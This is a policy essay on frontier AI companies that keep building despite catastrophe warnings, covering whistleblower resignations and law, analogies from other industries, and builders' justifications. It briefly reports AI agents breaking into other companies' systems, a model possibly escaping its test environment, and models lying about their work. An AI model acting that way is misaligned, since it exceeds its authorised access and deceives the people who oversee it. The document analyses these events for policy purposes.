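When a worried employee resigns, outsiders can see it, and Coxon's resignation is the best evidence that such a warning can reach lawmakers. Two days later, Semafor reported that three senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites sources who saw the resignation as a large part of the motive. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, thought the bill might appear the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and it was unclear whether the senators would introduce anything before the November election. New York's city council, which was considering a package of AI bills, invited Coxon to testify in October.

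The News International points out that Congress had ignored earlier warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It credits Hubinger for the different response to Coxon, because lawmakers find it hard to dismiss a warning that a senior employee confirms from inside the company. That is plausible, but Coxon resigned in the same summer that AI agents broke into other companies' systems. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers as reasons to act. There is no way to tell how much Coxon would have achieved without either the break-ins or Hubinger's confirmation.

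A company may become less cautious when employees who warn about its technology leave. Suppose ten people review a model and six think it is too dangerous to release. If three of those six resign in protest, the seven who remain favor release by four to three.

Many employees who worked on safety have left OpenAI. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

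These departures don't show that the remaining staff stopped worrying. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing, and some worried people arrived after the others left. Wang, for instance, returned in 2025 after leading a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. But signing a petition your employer endorses is easier than objecting to your own team's launch, and nobody has published a comparison of how often OpenAI's staff objected before and after the departures.

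The researchers whose objections stopped GPT-6.1 Astra had influence because they still worked at OpenAI. Critics who had resigned could not have tested it. But a respected researcher who stays may make the company look safer than it is. The evidence for this is indirect, but Hubinger's post is a good illustration. Hubinger warned of human extinction but also vouched for Anthropic's efforts, and that endorsement could reasonably reassure a nervous recruit.

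### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for certain reports. Most of those that cover private companies in the United States protect only reports that somebody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law does protect government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but no equivalent covers AI companies. Three measures are aimed at AI more directly:

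| | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate |
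| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, regulators and, in some circumstances, the public |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in the US Senate in May 2025 | Employees of AI companies | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law | Managers and the government |

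SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The act also protects only a narrow group of employees, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments made the group narrower. A pre-training researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify, and the act doesn't cover posts on social media in any case. It does make it easier for employees who qualify to prove their case. Once they show that their warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

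The European whistleblower directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law, but the AI Act expands what counts as a breach. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored one might be breaking the law. The directive also protects people who go public about an imminent danger. It offers little to employees in San Francisco, where much of the work takes place.

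The US Senate proposal, from the Republican Chuck Grassley, has the broadest definition of a danger. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version that also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The measure was still a proposal in August.

Until the law changes, an American employee who reports a serious but legal danger may have no protection. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. It is unclear whether current federal laws would have protected that person. SB 53 might not have helped either, since the break-in injured nobody and there is no sign that it caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

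Anthropic's share listing has closed a small part of the gap in legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. It could now protect an Anthropic researcher who reported that the company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not one who reported that it had disclosed the results truthfully and continued development.

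Even Grassley's wording might not cover the warnings that Coxon and Hubinger gave. The possible extinction of humanity is substantial, but "we have no plan to align superintelligence" is less specific than "this model can escape from its test environment". A law without this limit would also protect worried employees who revealed dangerous secrets, such as ways around a model's safeguards.

An employer's motive can also be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A law against retaliation helps in such a case only if a court can work out which account is true.

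Korbak's case exposes another gap, because California's SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and METR belongs to neither group. If companies give embedded evaluators the access they have promised, employees will routinely discuss dangerous findings with outsiders as part of their jobs, and the law does not mention those conversations.

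## Evidence from other industries and earlier technologies

Most of what outsiders know about the pressures inside AI companies comes from a few disputes, leaks and delayed models. Economists have much better data on some older kinds of competition, where they can count thousands of similar decisions and compare people under heavy pressure with people doing the same job under less.

### Competing for credit and for customers

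Scientists who determine a protein's three-dimensional shape deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Two teams often work on the same protein without knowing how far the other has got, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. The penalty for coming second is moderate. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that beaten teams are less likely to publish in top journals and receive 21% fewer citations.

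Even that much seems to make scientists careless. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive because it scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. One of the scores, resolution, measures the finest detail the experiment could detect, and researchers cannot manipulate it. To find out which proteins looked most rewarding, Hill and Stein used facts a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would get. Then they compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th.

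The promising structures were more likely to be the subject of a race (about 11%, compared with about 7%), and teams finished them more than two months faster. Although these proteins mattered most, their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

The difficulty of solving important proteins does not seem to fully explain why the more promising structures were worse. Hill and Stein's results hardly changed when they controlled for complexity. They also looked at structural-genomics teams, government-funded scientists whose job is to cover a wide range of proteins. These teams publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, against more than 80% for everybody else, so they have less reason to fear being beaten. The quality gap between more and less promising structures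 was smaller for these teams, though it should have been just as large if difficulty were the only cause. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also reported that they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be very competitive.

Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A poor protein structure can sit in an archive until somebody replaces it. A racing AI company has the same reason to skip checks, but it may not be able to redo the work later.

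Customers can add to the pressure when they want something that harms other people. New York State requires emissions tests for cars, and licensed private garages carry them out. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the period that *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers. Garages therefore cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by making the test easier to pass. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth more than $2,000 a year.

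Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 sites between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points in the chance of passing, depending on the controls used. Only 7% of cars failed, so even the lowest estimate means that with one more rival nearby, about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

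Dense neighbourhoods might have had cleaner cars or more skilful mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating:

- **Fleet sites.** Police departments, universities and utilities that tested only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. They had no customers to lose.
- **New garages.** About three-quarters of them closed within two years, and they responded to nearby rivals much more strongly than established garages did.
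- **Luxury cars.** Their owners seldom shop around for a test, and nearby competition had no significant effect on their results.

The strongest evidence came from a difference in how the test treated older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but the computer then lists several of its self-checks as unfinished until the car has been driven for a while. Cars built in 2000 or earlier could pass with two unfinished checks, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the faults was more likely to get an older car through. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer cars. The slightly stricter rule seems to have prevented most of the harm from competition.

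New York ran nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, at least one for every site, but it revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109, a total equal to about 1.5% of the sites in the study. An owner could easily decide that keeping a customer's repair business was worth the small risk of suspension. The result might be weaker in a market where garages could also compete on price.

### Why privately owned nuclear plants did not get worse

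From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. Until then, regulators had set prices that covered the owners' costs. Some policymakers expected the new owners to neglect safety to make more money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared nuclear reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales, so that nationwide trends in safety would cancel out. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure for workers than the trend at the other reactors would have predicted. They also produced considerably more electricity, which on its own might have led to more accidents.

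The improvement in safety is doubtful. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was statistically insignificant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms, but the more cautious conclusion is that safety did not worsen. Even that is evidence against the view that the profit motive always makes dangerous technology more dangerous.

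In a summary of her work for a general audience, Hausman (2014) suggests that the explanation is the cost of a shutdown. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner loses a lot of money when one is idle. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to operate, each day offline costs the owner $480,000, and a month costs more than $14 million, before any repairs. A utility whose regulator let it recover its costs had less to lose. Much of what kept a plant running also kept it safe, so the new owners had a stronger financial reason to do it.

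Hausman points out that her explanation relies on a strong safety regulator with the power to close a plant, and that the result might not hold under looser rules. Plant owners could not switch to a more lenient regulator, as New York drivers could when having their cars inspected. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events. The reviewers may have insisted on better designs, or some other difference between the plants may explain both the longer reviews and the fewer events, although the result held after controlling for many other factors.

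The nuclear owners were also not racing each other, because they had already built their plants and none could capture the electricity market by restarting a reactor a week before a rival. An AI company has a similar commercial incentive to make its models safe, because it will lose customers if a model attacks strangers or lies about its work. But it can also lose customers by releasing a good model too late, and the company itself usually decides whether a model is safe enough under its own safety framework.

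Hausman could not measure the risk of the worst accidents because they are too rare. She assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster, and she warns that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one. She also expects the incentive to run a plant safely to weaken when it is about to close, since an owner with no future profits to protect might skip repairs. An AI company that had fallen far behind and was running out of money could be in a similar position.

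### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

No statistical study can show how companies respond when the makers of a technology warn about a catastrophe, because there are too few cases. Histories of individual cases can at least show who gave the warning, how much money already depended on the work, whether rivals or substitutes existed, and why the work stopped or continued.

People most often hold up recombinant DNA research as a model for AI, and in that case the scientists did stop. Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might become dangerous, and Berg agreed to hold off on the experiment. Two years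 later, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), were copying foreign genes inside bacteria.

In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria drug resistance that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it, despite many protests.

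In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued the rules in July 1976. Harmless experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the most dangerous needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could stop funding anyone who broke the rules.

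Complying with the moratorium was fairly easy because it covered only some experiments, lasted about seven months, and came when nobody had a product to withdraw. Laboratories competed hard for credit, but most American ones depended on the same funder, which provided much of the restraint that companies would have to get from a common rule.

The scientists had more commercial interests than the usual story suggests. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, between the letter and the meeting. The application named as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Stanford staff worried about how this would look while the university was telling other scientists to "go slow". Berg feared that publicity about the patent would distract from the discussion of safety. Boyer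 co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, three months before the NIH issued its rules.

A race to clone the insulin gene followed, during which a UCSF laboratory used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi argues that these commercial contests provide little evidence that the rules worked. One breach is weak support for that argument, especially since the researcher seems to have misunderstood the plasmid's status. A larger problem was that the NIH's rules did not bind privately funded research, which was where the new money was going.

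The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be wrong. By 2004 scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and the NIH had dropped most of its restrictions long before. The moratorium therefore doesn't show whether restraint would last if the danger persisted while profits grew, which is the combination that worries people about AI.

Berg doubted that anyone could repeat Asilomar, but his reasons changed. In *Interview with Professor Paul Berg* (Rose, 2001), he regretted that universities had become commercial and scientists more guarded, but he thought a new Asilomar was impossible because entrenched constituencies, such as religious opponents of stem-cell research, would not be persuaded in a three-day meeting. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), he added "economic self-interest" to the obstacles, alongside ethical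 and religious conflict. He made the commercial point much more strongly in a 2008 essay for *Nature*, arguing that scientists at publicly funded institutions should act as early as possible because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

By that standard, frontier AI passed the deadline years ago. But the deadline may be less strict than Berg suggested, for two reasons. Hundreds of company scientists signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition in July 2026, so working for a company doesn't always keep scientists from speaking out. An agreement on frontier AI would also need the consent of only a few companies, whereas the moratorium needed the consent of laboratories around the world. However, Berg credited much of Asilomar's success to public trust, which the scientists earned by raising the alarm against their own interests. AI leaders have found that trust harder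 to earn because they own large stakes in the companies that a rule might protect.

### DuPont, Exxon and Meta

At DuPont, Exxon and Meta, the product was already on sale when the warning came.

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland worked at a university, so the warning came from outside the industry. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. But DuPont judged the evidence itself and spent most of the next decade arguing that it was insufficient.

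The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont largely gave up its search for substitutes a few years later, when further rules looked unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed the richer countries to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988, DuPont told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over much of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

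DuPont kept its promise fourteen years after the warning. It could afford to, because CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of its sales, and had become a cheap commodity that many rivals also made. DuPont was well placed to make the replacements, but they cost more, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. A treaty limiting every producer removed that obstacle and created a market for the substitutes, which gave DuPont a commercial reason to support it. That motive did not stop the treaty from working. The best-known replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to phase down in 2016.

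In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's top managers that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, and the average forecast, 0.2°C of warming per decade, was about right.

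Exxon's scientists published much of this research in journals. But for years the company's executives and advertisements stressed doubts about climate science that its own projections did not support. Exxon also belonged to an industry coalition that fought binding limits on emissions. The company, now ExxonMobil, denies that it misled the public. In 2019 a New York court rejected the state's claim that the company had deceived investors about the future costs of climate rules.

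The danger from Exxon's products was better established than the danger from DuPont's had been in 1974, but stopping would have cost Exxon far more. Its sales passed $100 billion in 1980, almost all of them from oil, gas and related products. No cheap substitute could run the world's cars, and rival producers would have supplied much of the oil that Exxon left in the ground. ExxonMobil made a record profit of nearly $56 billion in 2022. The company's scientists predicted global warming accurately for decades without changing what it sold, which suggests that better evidence alone is unlikely to make an AI company stop.

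Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also studied the harm its products might be doing. In a 2019 presentation, its researchers told colleagues that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls who had them. The public found out in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. Meta replied that the surveys were small and that girls struggling with most other problems more often said Instagram helped than hurt. People's own accounts are weak evidence of what caused their distress. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a stronger test, in which people who stayed off Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had ended that project because the method was flawed.

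Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which depends on how long people look at the screen. A change that made teenagers spend less time on Instagram might simply have sent them to TikTok, Snapchat or YouTube. Meta has added restrictions for teenagers, notably in 2024, but it has kept the product and the business model.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. Meta said it would appeal. Its revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the New Mexico penalty equals roughly 16 hours of sales. The sums matter less than what the verdicts suggest thousands of other claims might be worth.

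DuPont's internal documents helped the people who sued it over PFOA. Other companies may respond by studying harm less, or by letting lawyers decide which questions their researchers can ask.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet built. The proteins in every known living thing are made from building blocks of one "handedness", and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, it might infect people, animals and plants almost unnoticed, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not attack it. The scientists thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota,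 had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. She lost a line of research, but no company had customers or shareholders waiting for mirror bacteria. The recommendation still allowed work on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce. So far this is the kind of early action Berg recommended, though nobody has yet come close enough to building a mirror bacterium to be seriously tempted to continue.

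### The cases side by side

| | Who warned | Money at stake at the time | Rivals or substitutes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The scientists doing the work, in public | A patent application, but no products | Rival laboratories, mostly with one funder in the US | Seven-month pause, then rules that the NIH relaxed as fears faded |
| CFCs, 1974 | University chemists | A small share of DuPont's sales | Many rivals, and substitutes that cost more | DuPont agreed to stop in 1988, after a treaty |
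| Exxon, 1977 | Its own scientists, to managers and in journals | Nearly the whole business | Many rivals, and no cheap substitute | Production continued |
| Meta, 2019 | Its own researchers, inside the company | A large part of the business | Several rival apps | Product continued with new restrictions, and juries awarded damages in 2026 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists in the field, in public | Almost none | A few research groups | Adamala and others stopped before anyone had built it |

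In these cases, people stopped sooner when less money depended on the work. But these are famous cases chosen for comparison, not a representative sample. Historians remember Asilomar because the moratorium held, and the public knows about Exxon and Meta because journalists and lawyers obtained their documents. A company that quietly dropped a dangerous product after an internal warning probably wouldn't appear in a list like this, so the table may make companies look worse than they are.

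The claimed stakes also differ. Meta's researchers were worried about teenagers' health, and Exxon's about damage that would build up over decades. Mirror life comes closest to what AI leaders describe. Its critics feared infections that could kill a large share of plants, animals and people, but they thought they had at least ten years to prevent this. None of these warnings came from a chief executive who thought his industry's product might kill everyone and was raising billions of dollars to build the next version.

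## The reasons builders give for continuing

Leaders of frontier AI companies mostly accept that their product could cause a catastrophe, but argue that building it is still right. They give four main reasons: somebody else would build it anyway, a careful company leads its rivals to adopt its higher standards, delay causes deaths, and a hostile country might build it first. Each reason combines a factual claim with an ethical claim, and a critic can accept one and reject the other.

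| Reason | What would have to be true | What would have to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else would build it | Others would build it just as soon and no more safely | People may do harm that others would have done anyway |
| Race to the top | Rivals copy good practices, and this outweighs the extra speed | A company may add some danger in order to reduce the total |
| Cost of delay | AI would soon save many lives, and waiting would add little safety | Saving people alive today justifies risking everyone |
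| Rival state | Another country would keep going and arrive first | Its victory would be bad enough to justify the risk of racing |

### Somebody else would build it

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's lawyers quoted the email in a court filing in November 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's existence to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life-forms.

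Altman claimed that refusing to build the technology would be futile, and that a new venture would be better than Google because its technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and it would "aggressively support all regulation". OpenAI later opposed California's safety bill and removed the caps on its investors' profits. A founder's good intentions are weak evidence of how the company will behave once it needs billions of dollars.

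Other founders reasoned much as Altman did. Häggström points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI then grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each founder was right that others would build AI, partly because the others found the same argument convincing.

Some evidence suggests that an extra builder speeds up development. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff huge counteroffers, and OpenAI raised their pay by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk told his colleagues that they had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". Google would probably have launched a chatbot eventually without ChatGPT, but it would have been in less of a hurry. In most mathematical models of races, extra firms also speed up development. It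 is therefore plausible that somebody would have built AI without OpenAI, but much less plausible that they would have built it as soon.

If a company really is replaceable, there is still the question of whether that excuses it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who wishes that nobody developed chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because an equally good scientist would otherwise take it, and he notes that a hired killer could give the same reason.

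Glover replies by listing results that the scientist has overlooked. He judges actions by their results, so he can't argue that some jobs are always wrong. The scientist could do something useful elsewhere. Refusing on principle makes the work a little less respectable among colleagues, and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects can also compound, as when people who sell a falling currency frighten others into selling.

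Glover admits that these effects may be too small to matter for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, but says they would matter much more for somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell. The heads of AI companies are closer to Russell's situation. Even Jacob Coxon, whom few people had heard of, got senators' attention by resigning from Anthropic.

A company is likely to be partly replaceable, because rivals would build the same thing a little later or a little more carefully. Glover's story about bandits fits this case better. A hundred bandits each steal a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Feeling guilty, they come back the next week and each take a single bean from every bowl, so the villagers still go hungry but can't notice what any one bandit took. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, even though it is spread across all the villagers.

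*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, records a student's objection that each person's share of a harm may be too small to make their action wrong. Each driver in Los Angeles, for example, adds only a little to the smog. That is a reasonable defence for one driver, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies. If a new company raised the chance of human extinction from 10% to 10.5%, it would add 40 million expected deaths.

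Some people would refuse the weapons job even if refusing changed nothing, because they don't want to be the one who does the harm. Glover connects this view with the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires such people but thinks they can put their own moral purity ahead of other people's lives. His criticism supports builders who actually make the world safer, but not those who only expect to make no difference. Musk came close to the latter position in June 2025, when he said AI was happening with or without him and he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator.

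Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote that remark in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, but they doubt that this kind of calculation explains most builders. They think it more likely that people in the field have grown used to extreme risks, become attached to a hopeful idea about how to control AI, and never quite imagined the deaths they talk about.

### The race to the top

Anthropic claims to make a large difference by joining the race. A company that expected to make none would have a weak case for joining. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of the company's recruits chose it because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that after a few conversations those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the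 same effect, and rivals can use the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Amodei stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Some practices have spread roughly as he describes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. But governments were asking for safety commitments at the time, so Anthropic's example can't be the only reason. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let in embedded evaluators, and a White House accord then urged the industry to take similar steps. In that case, the pressure came from the government as well as from recruits.

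The frameworks later weakened. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI allowed itself to relax some requirements if a rival was careless. Companies can evidently also copy one another in weakening their precautions. A likely reason is that job applicants and customers can easily see and reward a published policy, which requires little of a company, but may not reward a company for falling six months behind. If so, the race to the top works best for precautions that require little sacrifice, and the pressure to race is strongest where the sacrifice is large.

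It also can't spread a solution that nobody has found, such as the plan for aligning a superintelligence that Evan Hubinger said Anthropic lacked.

Amodei says that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for staying in front, since a company slightly behind the leader might keep much of its influence while accelerating the field less. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and that its record vindicates the strategy. Outsiders can check some of those sacrifices, such as the delayed release of Claude Mythos Preview. But the argument also depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed, which outsiders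 can't observe.

Amodei argues more broadly that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build it, and that his critics wrongly treat it as fixed. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Yudkowsky and Soares already believe that nobody could safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, so their disagreement with him here is mostly factual.

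### The cost of waiting

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every delay will leave some people to die of diseases that AI would have cured.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about AI in the first place, has turned this thought into mathematics. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching immediately increases life expectancy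 compared with never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anybody in the industry proposes never building it, so the more useful question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate, r, while people go on dying at a yearly rate of m₀, which would fall to m₁ after a successful launch. His equations imply that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

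(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, further delay stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. Another year's work would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, and ordinary deaths during the year would cancel that gain. If the risk starts at 25%, the top of Amodei's range for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, the wait would be nearly three years. Even this argument for haste therefore supports a longer delay than any AI company has made.

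The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. In the model, people have an average of 40 years left and the same risk of death every year, so 2.5% die annually. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With that lower rate, the risk at which to launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait when the risk starts at 25% grows to more than a decade, even allowing for today's population getting older.

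Bostrom's more elaborate versions usually favour shorter pauses, of months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a company has built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore advises moving quickly to that point and slowing down before full deployment. However, that is when a company would have most to gain by beating its rivals, and he acknowledges that a leader has little room to pause if its lead is only a few months.

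He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or chips could keep improving, making progress explosive when the pause ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but most of them apply much less to a company that slows down and uses up its own lead than to a worldwide ban.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people already alive. Bostrom openly acknowledges this, and in 2003 he showed that very long delays can be worthwhile when future generations count. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied that he would not call this standpoint correct but thought it could be part of a more plausible view. A reader there worried that others would quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed, without the assumptions behind it.

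Häggström also doubts that many ordinary people would accept a 20% chance of dying in 2030, along with everybody they know, for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some aversion to risk, but not for people's concern about humanity's future. He does, however, point out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a comfortable 30-year-old's caution could deprive them of their only chance to benefit.

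Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, given the other dangers it faces. But Binder also found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more risk than that. Even a sound argument that delay is harmful is therefore a poor reason to let a company's leaders decide when to deploy AGI.

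### If another country gets there first

Axios reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not join one, and said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he draws a different conclusion about speed.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the argument about China is an afterthought, because OpenAI's founders didn't make it when they began. Altman's email supports this, since he named Google as the rival. But a reason people adopt late can still be a good one, and a government may have worried about China all along.

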